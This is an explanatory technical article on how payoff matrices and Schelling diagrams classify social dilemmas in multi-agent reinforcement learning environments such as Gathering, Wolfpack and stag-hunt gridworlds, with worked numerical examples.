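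The same problem affects a payoff matrix. Suppose a researcher has five defecting policies whose true average returns against other defectors vary with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of P is then at least about 1.3 (3 divided by √5), however many episodes the policies play. The averages in step 6 can therefore converge fully and still be wrong for another five policies.

### Units and distances

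Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the dilemma type. The added amount cancels out of every inequality, including 2R > T + S, where it appears twice on each side.

Demir and colleagues give an example with two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. With years in prison counted as negative payoffs, the prisoner without a conviction has R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. The other has −6, −8, −5 and −7. Greed and fear are both 1 for each prisoner. When Demir and colleagues rescale each prisoner's payoffs to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), greed and fear both fall to 0.33. Both prisoners still face a prisoner's dilemma, but their point is now much closer to the centre of the plane.

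Distances on the plane of greed and fear mean little unless payoffs are on a common scale. If apples in Gathering grew back faster and every return doubled, greed and fear would double too, but the relative incentives would stay the same.

A common remedy is to rescale each game so that R = 1 and P = 0, which divides greed and fear by R − P. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) does this when it defines the three types. In Yasir and colleagues' three stag hunts, raw fear is always about 1.5 points, but rescaled fear is 0.11 with fixed starts, 0.17 when only the agents start at random, and 0.24 when the stag does too. The raw values are the points at stake in an episode, and rescaling expresses them relative to what the pair gains from cooperating. Rescaling works badly when R is close to P, because a small error in either then changes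 the rescaled values a lot.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is only sure to preserve the dilemma if all episodes have the same length. In Yasir and colleagues' game, an episode lasts until both agents have received a reward. A penalty per step lowers the total reward more for pairs that take longer, so it can change the dilemma.

### Discounted or total reward?

The formal definition uses discounted returns, but Leibo and colleagues fill their payoff matrices with the rewards collected during an episode. The two methods can lead to different classifications when the gains from defecting come late.

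In Gathering, an attacker gives up some apples now to collect more once its rival is gone. If it discounts future rewards steeply, the later apples no longer make up for the early loss, so defecting doesn't increase its discounted return, even though it still ends the episode with more apples.

Suppose two peaceful agents each collect an apple every ten steps. A defector collects nothing for the first 50 steps while it hunts its rival, then collects an apple every five steps. Over a 1,000-step episode, it gets 190 apples instead of 100, so greed is 90. Greed falls to about 2 with a discount factor of 0.99 and to about −1.7 with 0.95. If fear stayed positive and the other conditions held, the same behaviour would form a prisoner's dilemma at 0.99 and a stag hunt at 0.95.

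Discounting has a different effect when defecting is rewarded immediately and the harm comes later, as when agents strip an orchard that would otherwise have regrown. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls such dilemmas intertemporal. Steep discounting preserves the immediate gain but shrinks the later harm. The payoff for mutual defection (P) may then be no lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), in which case the game fails R > P and no longer counts as a dilemma.

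The discount factor also affects what agents learn. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained with less discounting defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack, and they suggest that in Gathering this is because tagging only brings rewards later. To classify the dilemma by the objective the agents were trained on, a researcher would have to discount the returns in the payoff matrix at the rate used in training. Undiscounted returns show which dilemma the agents face if only the total each has collected by the end matters.

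## How are payoff curves drawn and read for more than two agents?

A payoff table for two agents with two choices each has four cells. Each additional agent doubles that number, so five agents need 32 cells with five payoffs in each. Hughes and colleagues call this unwieldy because the table becomes a tensor, a block of numbers with one dimension per player.

If the agents are interchangeable, most of those 160 numbers are repeats, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of its co-players cooperate. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023) points out that this leaves six different payoffs for three agents. For N agents it leaves 2N, so a group of five needs only ten.

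### From a table to two curves

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew the payoffs of a yes-or-no choice as a pair of curves. He began with ice hockey players who went without helmets. One player thought this was foolish but went without one because the others did. He expected that everyone would wear a helmet without complaint if the league required it. Each player's preference depended on how many others chose the same way.

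In a group of N agents, let C(x) be the return of an agent that cooperates when x of the others cooperate, and let D(x) be its return if it defects instead. A Schelling diagram plots both curves against x, which runs from 0 to N − 1. The heights of the two curves at any x are what one agent would get from cooperating and from defecting, given what the others are doing.

Researchers estimate the curves by simulating every mix of the labelled policies and averaging the returns of the cooperators and the defectors separately. For five agents, the six possible mixes give the ten values as follows.

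| Cooperators in the group | Cooperators' average return | Defectors' average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | D(0) |
| 1 | C(0) | D(1) |
| 2 | C(1) | D(2) |
| 3 | C(2) | D(3) |
| 4 | C(3) | D(4) |
| 5 | C(4) | – |

The two values plotted at the same x come from different rows. C(2) is what cooperators earn in a group with three cooperators, while D(2) is what defectors earn in a group with two. The cooperators' column is shifted by one because x counts only the other cooperators in the group, not the agent itself.

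The table also shows which points have the least data. An episode with four cooperators and one defector gives four returns for C(3) but only one for D(4). C(0) also gets only one return per episode. Fear depends on C(0) and greed on D(4), so if each mix has the same number of episodes, both measures use the least-sampled points of the curves.

### What the diagram assumes

Like the two-agent matrix, the diagram allows only two choices, so it leaves out policies that fall between the two labels.

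A payoff curve also treats the agents as interchangeable. If one agent can clean a river twice as fast as the others, the group's return depends on whether that agent cooperates, which a count of cooperators doesn't show. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* restricts its formal definitions to symmetrical games for this reason.

Finally, payoffs must depend only on how many agents cooperate, not on how they are arranged. Schelling gives an example where this fails. Each person has a 60-watt bulb, needs 100 watts of light to read, and gets half as much light from a neighbour's bulb as from their own. If people sit in a circle with all the lights on, each gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and can read. If they sit in a line, the two people at the ends get only 90 watts, so they switch off their bulbs. That leaves their neighbours with 90 watts too, and so on until all the lights are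 off.

The arrangement of agents also matters in the simulated commons, because apple regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby. A restrained harvester may do well among other restrained harvesters but not when it shares its patch with a greedy agent. Researchers can still average over random starting positions, which also evens out differences due only to where agents start. The curves then describe a typical arrangement, but an agent in a particular spot may face quite different incentives.

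### The conditions for a social dilemma

Hughes and colleagues extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma to N players, and Guo and colleagues still used their version in 2026. In terms of C and D, it requires:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): each agent does better when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): each agent does better when all cooperate than when it cooperates alone.
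3. Fear, meaning D(x) > C(x) for sufficiently small x, or greed, meaning D(x) > C(x) for sufficiently large x, or both.

With two agents, x can only be 0 or 1, so C(1) is R, C(0) is S, D(1) is T and D(0) is P. The conditions become R > P, R > S, and at least one of P > S and T > R, the same as those for the matrix game.

The list has no counterpart of 2R > T + S, the condition that rules out gains from taking turns. The second condition, redundant in the matrix, therefore excludes some games that the other conditions allow. For example, a two-player game with R = 3, S = 4, T = 5 and P = 0 passes the first condition and has greed, so only the second condition, R > S, excludes it.

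Another consequence is that universal cooperation need not be the best outcome for the group. In Schelling's vaccination example, the protection each additional vaccination gives others tapers off before everyone is vaccinated, while each vaccination still carries a risk. The best vaccination rate is then probably below 100%. Schelling's definition of a many-person prisoner's dilemma leaves open whether universal cooperation is best, and he treated this as a question to settle for each case.

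*Smale Strategies For The N-Person Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) assumes that every additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff. With two players, this is stricter than the old condition, 2R > T + S, because it also requires T + S > 2P.

The phrases "sufficiently small" and "sufficiently large" make the definition weaker than it looks. The smallest possible x is 0 and the largest is N − 1, so a game has fear whenever D(0) > C(0) and greed whenever D(N − 1) > C(N − 1). All the conditions together depend on only four numbers, the end points of the two curves, so in a group of five the other six values can be anything.

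### Two ways of counting cooperators

Published formulas write C and D in different notation, and the indices don't always match. Hughes and colleagues define R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) as the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a group that contains ℓ cooperators in total. Their diagram plots R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ), which are C(ℓ) and D(ℓ). But their conditions for fear and greed compare R_d(i) with R_c(i), without shifting the index by one, and their second condition uses R_c(0), although a group with no cooperators has no average cooperator payoff.

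The unshifted comparison gives wrong answers if taken literally. With two players and i = 1, it compares T with S rather than with R. The stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1 would appear to have greed, since 3 is more than 0, although no player gains by defecting on a cooperator. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues apply the same symbols to the three standard games and evidently count only co-players, which makes the comparison correct. The sensible fix is to read every index in the conditions as a count of co-players.

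Later papers repeat the problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* repeats the definition with both ways of counting. Guo and colleagues print the cooperators' curve as R_c(i) + 1, which would add 1 to the return instead of to the number of cooperators. Perolat and colleagues describe one curve as a function of the number of players who choose an option and the other as a function of the number of *other* players who choose it, but put both on an axis that runs to N. By contrast, *Smale Strategies For The N-Person Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* counts all cooperators and accounts for the shift by comparing a cooperator's payoff among k cooperators with a defector's payoff among k − 1.

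In a group with m cooperators, the defectors are better off than the cooperators if D(m) exceeds C(m − 1). But a cooperator would gain by defecting only if D(m − 1) exceeds C(m − 1), because its switch would leave m − 1 cooperators.

A public good shows how far apart the answers can be. In the version in *Smale Strategies for Network Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2015), everyone receives f(k) when k agents contribute, and each contributor pays c. So

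C(x) = f(x + 1) − c and D(x) = f(x).

In any mixed group, each non-contributor's payoff is exactly c higher than each contributor's. An agent still raises its own payoff by contributing whenever f(x + 1) − f(x) is greater than c.

Suppose each contribution in a group of five adds 5 points to everyone's payoff and costs the contributor 4. When two agents contribute, they get 6 each and the other three get 10 each. But a non-contributor who contributed too would get 15 − 4 = 11. Contributing is always better by 1 point, so the game has neither fear nor greed. A researcher who plotted the payoffs of contributors and non-contributors against the total number of contributors would see the non-contributors' curve above the contributors' for every mixed group, and might report a prisoner's dilemma.

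### Which groups are stable?

A group with m cooperators is stable, or in a pure equilibrium, if no single cooperator would rather defect and no single defector would rather cooperate:

C(m − 1) ≥ D(m − 1) and D(m) ≥ C(m).

If nobody cooperates, only the second part applies, and universal defection is stable when D(0) ≥ C(0). If everybody cooperates, only the first part applies, and universal cooperation is stable when C(N − 1) ≥ D(N − 1).

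On the diagram, a stable mixed group with m cooperators lies between x = m − 1 and x = m. The cooperators' curve must be at least as high as the defectors' at m − 1, and the defectors' curve must be at least as high as the cooperators' at m. Hughes and colleagues suggest thinking of the higher curve as exerting pressure on the number of cooperators, downward where defecting gives the higher payoff and upward where cooperating does. The two pressures meet at a stable mixed group.

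Learning agents may not reach a stable group, even if one exists. Stability means only that no agent gains by switching alone, so several agents may be able to leave a stable group together and all gain.

### Dominance and crossings

If the defectors' curve is higher at every x, defecting dominates, and universal defection is the only stable outcome. Schelling requires this of a many-person prisoner's dilemma. He also requires both curves to rise with the number of cooperators, and a large enough group of cooperators to be better off than if everyone had defected. His definition is much stricter than checking for fear and greed, because it restricts both curves at every x.

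When the curves cross once, the direction of the crossing determines which outcomes are stable. If cooperating is better on the left and defecting is better on the right, agents want to cooperate when few others do and free-ride when many do, as in chicken, and some number of cooperators in between is stable. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) describes a snowdrift game like this, where clearing snow is the best choice if nobody else does it and leaving it to the others is best otherwise. The stable outcome is therefore that exactly one agent clears snow.

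If the curves cross the other way, defecting is better on the left and cooperating is better on the right. Both ends are stable, as in the stag hunt, and the crossing is a tipping point between them. For example, a person may want to carry a weapon if everybody else is armed but prefer to go without if nobody is. To move from the bad end to the good one, enough people have to switch together to pass the crossing, but once they have, nobody needs to enforce the result.

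If both curves are straight lines, their end points are enough to tell these cases apart, because the gap between them also changes linearly. If defecting is better at both ends, it is therefore better everywhere in between. This doesn't always hold for curves that bend, because they can cross twice between the end points.

Schelling's example of payoff curves that cross twice is a committee meeting. Staying away is better when so few others attend that there's no chance of a quorum, and also when so many attend that one more person isn't needed. Attending is better in between, when one more person could make the quorum. He finds two equilibria, one where nobody attends and another at the upper crossing, where enough people do.

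### Slopes, averages and viable coalitions

The gap between the curves shows how an agent's choice affects its own payoff, and their slopes show how it affects everyone else's, which economists call an externality. If both curves rise, an additional cooperator benefits all the others, whatever they chose. If one rises and the other falls, an additional cooperator benefits agents who made one choice and harms those who made the other. In Schelling's example of two highways, a driver who switches from the first to the second reduces congestion on the first and increases it on the second.

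The slope of a payoff curve can also change sign as the number of cooperators grows. Schelling imagines a population that might switch from counting in tens to counting in twelves. Each person would rather keep the old system whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all had switched. Judged by its end points, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But everyone is confused when half the people use each system, so both curves dip in the middle. The first people to cooperate by switching therefore make things worse for everyone, including those who keep counting in tens.

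To find the best outcome for the group as a whole, researchers add a third curve for the average return. With m cooperators, it is

A(m) = [m × C(m − 1) + (N − m) × D(m)] / N.

The average payoff curve starts at D(0), where everyone defects, and ends at C(N − 1), where everyone cooperates. Its highest point is the collective maximum. The group at that point is often not stable and may include some defectors.

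The minimum viable coalition is the smallest number of agents who can make themselves better off by cooperating than they would be if everyone defected. It is the smallest m for which C(m − 1) > D(0). *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* notes that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to resolve when this number is larger.

In a prisoner's dilemma, members of a viable coalition are better off than if everyone defected, but each would do better still by leaving, so the coalition can break up. The total payoff across all agents can also be highest with fewer cooperators than the minimum viable coalition needs. Those cooperators would then be worse off than under universal defection, unless the agents took turns cooperating or the others compensated them.

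### Three contributors out of five

In an example threshold game, five agents each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. If at least three contribute, everyone receives 10, and otherwise nobody receives anything. Each contributor loses 4 either way.

| Co-players who contribute (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), contribute | −4 | −4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D(x), don't contribute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
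| D(x) − C(x) | 4 | 4 | −6 | 4 | 4 |

The game meets every condition in the N-player definition. C(4) = 6 exceeds both D(0) = 0 and C(0) = −4, and fear and greed are both 4. Someone who saw only the end points would place the game in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant and conclude that defection dominates.

It doesn't, because in the middle column, where exactly two co-players contribute, the agent's choice decides whether the project succeeds, and it earns 6 by contributing and 0 by not contributing. The next table applies the equilibrium rule to every possible number of contributors.

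| Contributors (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | 0 | −4 | −8 | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| Stable? | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

An outcome with exactly three contributors is stable because any of the three would drop from 6 to 0 by leaving, and either of the other two would drop from 10 to 6 by joining. Three is also the minimum viable coalition and gives the highest total payoff, 38 against 30 when all five contribute. A fourth or fifth contribution would lower the contributor's payoff by 4 and add nothing, so the two defectors don't reduce the group's total.

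Some difficulty remains because a group in which nobody contributes is also stable. An agent that started contributing would lose 4 points, and two that started together would lose 4 each. Once two agents contribute, the outcome depends on who changes their choice next. A third agent would gain 6 by joining them, but either of the two would gain 4 by stopping. The agents also disagree about who should contribute, since contributors end with 6 and the others with 10.

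This disagreement is harder to settle if the agents all behave alike. Suppose each of an agent's four co-players contributes independently with the same probability q. The agent's contribution is decisive only if exactly two of them contribute, which has probability 6q²(1 − q)². This probability is highest at q = ½, where it is 0.375. Even then, contributing gains the agent an average of only 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 points, less than the 4 it gives up, so at every value of q the agent does better by not contributing. To reach the stable group of three, the agents have to settle into different roles, for example with some learning to contribute while the rest learn to rely on them.

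## Do resource abundance and reward size change the dilemma between two agents?

Scarce apples can make learning agents more aggressive. Scarcity can also change the rewards for aggression and restraint, and therefore which dilemma the agents face. Either effect can occur without the other. Agents may start fighting over apples while the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, or they may stay peaceful while it changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

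*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the dilemma as a property of the empirical game over policies, not of any single state of the world. Researchers therefore need the payoffs to identify the dilemma, because neither the number of apples on the map nor the agents' conduct is enough.

Leibo and colleagues studied how the settings of Gathering and Wolfpack affect learning and payoffs. For learning, they trained new agents at many settings. For payoffs, they had the same cooperators and defectors, trained at the extreme settings, play each other at every setting.

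### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

In Gathering, slow-growing apples and long removals both made agents more aggressive. When an agent's firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

Competition for apples is the only reason to shoot, which also explains the effect of long removals. A longer removal doesn't deter the shooter, because it gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", but it falls only on the agent that is hit.

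When apples were very plentiful, agents didn't learn to fight, even if they gave a lot of weight to future rewards. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by having the whole map to itself.

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary of the study for general readers, says that agents coexist peacefully when there are enough apples and tag each other when there are few. It also says that Gathering shares many characteristics of the prisoner's dilemma. Firing rates can't show that scarcity turns Gathering into a prisoner's dilemma, though a reader could easily conclude this from the summary.

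### Which dilemma does Gathering form?

Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues attribute the greed in these games to the temptation to remove a rival and collect all the apples, and the fear to the danger of being removed by a rival who defects.

An agent facing an aggressor does better by fighting too, so P is higher than S. Two aggressors typically take turns tagging each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent paired with an aggressor never has the apples to itself.

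Leibo and colleagues' plot of greed against fear shows each game's payoffs by position and the type of game by colour, but it doesn't show how fast the apples grew. Readers therefore can't tell from the plot whether the exceptions to the prisoner's dilemma came from games with plentiful apples.

The study also gives no count of each type, only the word "most", and the points have no error bars. A point just above the zero-greed line might fall below it if the researchers repeated the matches with newly trained agents.

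Gathering is thus much better evidence about how abundance affects behaviour than about how it affects dilemma type. Aggression clearly varied with abundance. If the plentiful worlds were mostly prisoner's dilemmas too, abundance changed the agents' learned behaviour but not the dilemma type. But some settings were not dilemmas at all, and if those were the plentiful ones, abundance changed both.

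### How supply could change the type

The supply of apples can change the dilemma even if the policies stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, two agents can each gather at most 10 apples in an episode. An agent that has the field to itself gets the whole supply, up to that limit. Two agents that share the field each get half the supply, up to the same limit.

An aggressor paired with a peaceful agent has the field to itself 60% of the time and shares it the other 40%. When both agents are aggressors, each has the field to itself 30% of the time, and they share it the remaining 40%. The time an aggressor spends aiming reduces its harvest by 1 apple.

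With a supply of 10, an agent alone gathers at a rate of 10 and an agent that shares gathers at a rate of 5. The payoffs are

- R = 5
- T = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 7
- S = 0.4 × 5 = 2
- P = 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 4

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table compares it with a case where the supply is 20 and each agent gathers at a rate of 10 whether or not it shares the field. In the last row, the supply is 10 again, but fights are more destructive. Two aggressors are each alone on the field only 20% of the time, share it 10% of the time, and are both out of the game 50% of the time.

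| World | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Supply 20 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 2 | stag hunt |
| Supply 10, destructive fights | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | chicken |

Doubling the supply removes greed as a reason to attack, because an agent already gathers all it can while sharing and would only lose the apple by attacking a peaceful partner. Fear is unchanged, because a peaceful agent that meets an aggressor is off the field 60% of the time and can cut that to 30% by fighting back.

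Agents in the richest worlds become peaceful, which Leibo and colleagues explain by saying that one agent can't use all the apples. That accounts for the loss of greed but doesn't rule out fear, which would leave a stag hunt. Two agents that learn together in a stag hunt may both become peaceful and never find out what an aggressor would do to them, so their behaviour can look the same as in a world with no dilemma. Only a match between a peaceful agent and an aggressor would distinguish the two cases.

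In the example, greed is 5 − 0.3 × supply when the supply is between 10 and 20, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the supply rises above about 16.7. Below 10, greed and fear are both 0.3 × supply − 1. When the supply is under about 3.3, both are negative and the dilemma disappears, because there is too little to fight over. Greater scarcity therefore doesn't always strengthen the incentive to defect.

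Removal time can matter in the same way. Suppose an aggressor is alone on the field for a share *a* of the episode, and two aggressors split that time equally. With a supply of 10, greed and fear both equal 5*a* − 1. Neither remains if removals are short enough to keep *a* below 20%, but longer removals create a prisoner's dilemma.

In chicken, fights hurt both sides so much that a peaceful agent does better by not fighting back. This happens in the example because both aggressors are out of the game half the time. That is unlikely in Gathering. An agent that is out can't shoot, so with two agents, both can be out only if they tag each other at the same moment.

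### Later versions of Gathering

Wang and colleagues rebuilt Gathering so that apples grow back after 40 steps and removed agents return after 20. They used a different learning method, actor-critic, in which one part of the agent's network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. They trained defectors by rewarding them only for their own apples, and cooperators by also rewarding them half as much for the other agent's apples. They then matched blends of the two policies against each other.

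An agent earned more as its policy became less cooperative, however cooperative the other agent was, so both greed and fear were present. Their total reward rose when both became more cooperative. Wang and colleagues conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. This supports Leibo and colleagues' result, though Wang and colleagues used a different learning method and labelled policies differently.

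But they report the payoffs as shades on a heat map, which makes it hard to judge how large greed and fear are. They also used only one growth time and one removal time, so their experiment can't show whether abundance changes the type of dilemma.

More recent work uses Gathering for other purposes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has language models write the agents' policies. In its version, apples grow back every 25 steps and removed agents stay out for 25 steps. It measures outcomes for the whole group, such as how late in an episode agents still collect apples and how much of the time they are in play. These measures can reveal a conflict, but they don't separate T from S.

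*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a four-agent version with programmed policies, and warns that cooperation there comes from optimising the agents jointly and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. If every agent runs the same program, none can defect alone, so episodes where all are peaceful or all are aggressive could give the payoffs for universal cooperation and universal defection, but not the gain from being the only defector.

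### Wolfpack and the value of hunting together

In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the group bonus, the extra reward each wolf gets for a joint capture. The bonus reflects the idea that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers, while a lone wolf risks losing it.

In training, a larger bonus led to more wolves per capture, as a larger radius did. This is a result about learned behaviour.

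Wolfpack is the study's best evidence that the environment can change the dilemma. In the payoff analysis, its games included prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. The researchers drew on the same two sets of policies at every setting, so the variety must come from the settings or from chance errors in the payoffs, not from differences in what agents had learned. Chance could easily move a game across a nearby boundary, but it is a less convincing explanation for points well inside different quadrants.

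In their introduction, Leibo and colleagues report as their main result that Gathering and Wolfpack both have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. This is consistent with their also finding chicken and stag hunt in Wolfpack, because their definition only requires some settings and policies to form the dilemma. But a description of Wolfpack as a prisoner's dilemma is incomplete unless it also gives the bonus and the radius.

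Leibo and colleagues don't explain which settings led to which type in Wolfpack, but some of the bonus's effect follows from how the game works. A trained policy chooses actions from an image of the map, which doesn't show the size of the reward. If the policies stay fixed, a larger bonus therefore changes only the reward for a joint capture, not how the wolves move or how many captures they make.

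Each payoff is then the number of solo captures plus the number of joint captures times *b*, where *b* is the value of a joint capture to each wolf and a solo capture is worth 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that matches between pack hunters and solitary hunters produce these captures per wolf:

- two pack hunters make 10 joint captures, so R = 10*b*
- two solitary hunters make 6 solo captures each and happen to share 1, so P = 6 + *b*
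- in a mixed pair, the solitary hunter makes 9 solo captures, the pack hunter makes none, and they share 2, so T = 9 + 2*b* and S = 2*b*

| Value of a joint capture (*b*) | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 8 | −7 | 4 | stag hunt |
| 7 | 70 | 23 | 14 | 13 | −47 | −1 | no dilemma |

Greed is 9 − 8*b*, so it disappears once a joint capture is worth more than about 1.1 solo captures. Fear is 6 − *b*, so it persists until a joint capture is worth 6 solo captures. A pack hunter with a solitary partner makes few joint captures, so raising their value helps it only a little. As with the apples, increasing the reward removes greed first and leaves a stag hunt.

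These numbers don't produce chicken, which would require a pack hunter to earn more beside a solitary hunter than each of two solitary hunters earns. This could happen if the pack hunter stays close enough to share most of its partner's captures, while two solitary hunters get in each other's way. A large capture radius might make sharing easier.

Unequal rewards can also create a dilemma where equal ones would not. In Wang and colleagues' other game, Apple-Pear, one agent prefers an apple and the other a pear. An agent earns 1 for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 for every move. A cooperator takes only its preferred fruit, while a defector takes both if it can. Wang and colleagues again report a prisoner's dilemma.

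To see why the 0.5 matters, ignore the cost of moving and suppose that a defector always beats a cooperator to both fruits, while two defectors get one fruit each at random. If the less preferred fruit is worth *v*, then

R = 1, T = 1 + *v*, S = 0 and P = (1 + *v*) / 2.

At *v* = 0.5, T is 1.5 and P is 0.75, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising *v* to 1 increases the reward for defecting on a cooperator, but it also raises P until it equals R. Two defectors who end up with each other's fruit are then no worse off than two cooperators, so the game no longer meets the first condition for a social dilemma, R > P.

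### Same rewards, different behaviour

Leibo and colleagues changed the environment and then measured both behaviour and payoffs. Yasir and colleagues kept the rewards constant in their grid version of the stag hunt. They made the agents' starting places either fixed or random, did the same for the stag's, and had the stag move either towards the nearest agent or at random, which gave eight versions of the game.

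The researchers trained independent agents five times in each version, for about 4 million steps per run. A shared stag gave each agent 25 points and a plant gave 2, so a pair that always hunted together would earn a combined 50 points per episode, and a pair that always foraged would earn 4. In five versions, the pairs ended up earning well over 4 points but less than 50, which indicates a mixture of hunting and foraging. In the other three, they rarely earned more than 4.

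All three foraging versions had a randomly moving stag. Yasir and colleagues conclude that greater complexity, which they measure by the amount of randomness, drives agents to forage. But the relationship between randomness and foraging is not entirely consistent, as this table of the four versions with a randomly moving stag shows.

| Agents' start | Stag's start | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
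| Fixed | Fixed | almost only foraging |
| Random | Fixed | almost only foraging |
| Fixed | Random | hunting and foraging |
| Random | Random | almost only foraging |

When the agents started in fixed places, making the stag's starting place random as well led to more hunting. The stag's movement clearly matters, but the total amount of randomness doesn't predict behaviour on its own.

Yasir and colleagues estimated payoff matrices only for the three foraging versions, and all three were stag hunts. Some of the five other versions may be a different type of game, so comparing the two groups can't establish that the same dilemma led to different behaviour.

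The study does establish this with cooperators that first learned to hunt in worlds where plants were worthless. After the original rewards were restored, they kept earning far more than foragers could, in the same three versions where normally trained agents had settled on gathering plants. Both groups faced the same rules and rewards, so their different outcomes came from their training histories.

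That is possible because mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both stable in a stag hunt. Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that foraging is the safer choice for an agent unsure what its partner will do.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, set out a way to check this. An agent should hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above

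p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The lower this threshold, the wider the range of beliefs that favour hunting. Hunting is usually defined as risk-dominant if the threshold is below one half, and foraging if it is above. For the first agent's payoffs in Yasir and colleagues' matrices, the formula gives a threshold of about 10% with fixed starts, 14% when only the agents start at random, and 19% when the stag does too. Hunting is therefore risk-dominant in all three versions. Foraging is the better choice only if the agent is at least 80% sure that its partner will forage.

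So the payoffs between fully trained policies don't explain why the agents settled on foraging. A likelier reason is that hunting is hard to learn. Early in training, neither agent knows how to meet the other at a moving target, so an agent that heads for the stag usually arrives alone and loses a point. It discovers the plants long before its partner learns to meet it at the stag.

Another experiment by Yasir and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a single network to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. This removes the dilemma, because there is no partner to distrust, yet the network also did badly in the same three versions. Independent agents still foraged even with tuned learning settings and longer training of about 48 million steps. Yasir and colleagues see this as evidence that complexity itself is responsible, but the single controller's failure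 suggests that much of the difficulty comes from learning to coordinate rather than from a conflict of interest.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments show that reward size can influence behaviour without changing the type of game. In their matrix version, hunting together earns each agent 2 and foraging always earns 1. They varied *g*, the payoff for hunting alone. The game is a stag hunt for any *g* below 1, but hunting earns more on average than foraging only if the partner hunts with a probability above (1 − *g*) / (2 − *g*). This threshold rises from 50% when *g* is 0 to 75% when *g* is −2. As *g* fell, pairs of agents that learned by trial and error learned to hunt together less often.

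The researchers also trained some agents to give their partner's reward the same weight as their own. Making just one agent in a pair prosocial in this way improved the chances of joint hunting almost as much as making both prosocial. The points for each outcome stayed the same, so the game was still a stag hunt when measured by the agents' returns.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, where agents pick up a stag or a hare and then meet to receive payoffs. An agent that brings a stag to a partner with a hare gets 0, and the partner gets 2. In the same world with the same rewards, highly risk-averse agents learned to bring hares, while agents with little risk aversion learned to bring stags.

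That game's payoff table comes from its rules instead of being estimated from play. Hares are close to where the agents start and stags are in the corners, so an agent going for a stag walks further and may complete fewer meetings in a 75-step episode. Stag hunting could therefore have less of an advantage in returns over a whole episode than it does in the table.

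## Which dilemmas have been found in environments with many agents?

Researchers have drawn Schelling diagrams for several environments with five to twelve agents. In most of these environments, either agents may overharvest a shared resource or too few of them may do work that benefits everyone. The table shows what the ends of the payoff curves imply. Fear depends on the end where all co-players defect, and greed depends on the end where they all cooperate.

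| Environment | Agents | Cooperating means | Fear | Greed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons game | 12 | not tagging | yes | yes | probably not a dilemma, because R > P is doubtful |
| Harvest | 5 | sparing thin patches | likely | likely | probably prisoner's dilemma |
| Cleanup | 5 | cleaning the river | no | yes | chicken |
| OpenHarvest | 5 | caring about the group's total | yes | yes | prisoner's dilemma |
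| OpenCleanup | 5 | caring about the group's total | no | yes | chicken |
| Boat race | 6 | paddling | yes | no | stag hunt |

### Tagging in the commons game

Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on a large open map of apple patches. An empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.1 per step if more than four apples are within two squares of it. The probability is 0.05 with three or four apples, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, so lack of skill alone doesn't explain why groups deplete them.

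Perolat and colleagues use a Schelling diagram to compare agents that can tag with agents that can't. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers, however many non-taggers there were. The researchers conclude that tagging is the dominant strategy and that the only equilibrium is for all twelve agents to tag. They call this equilibrium socially deficient because the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

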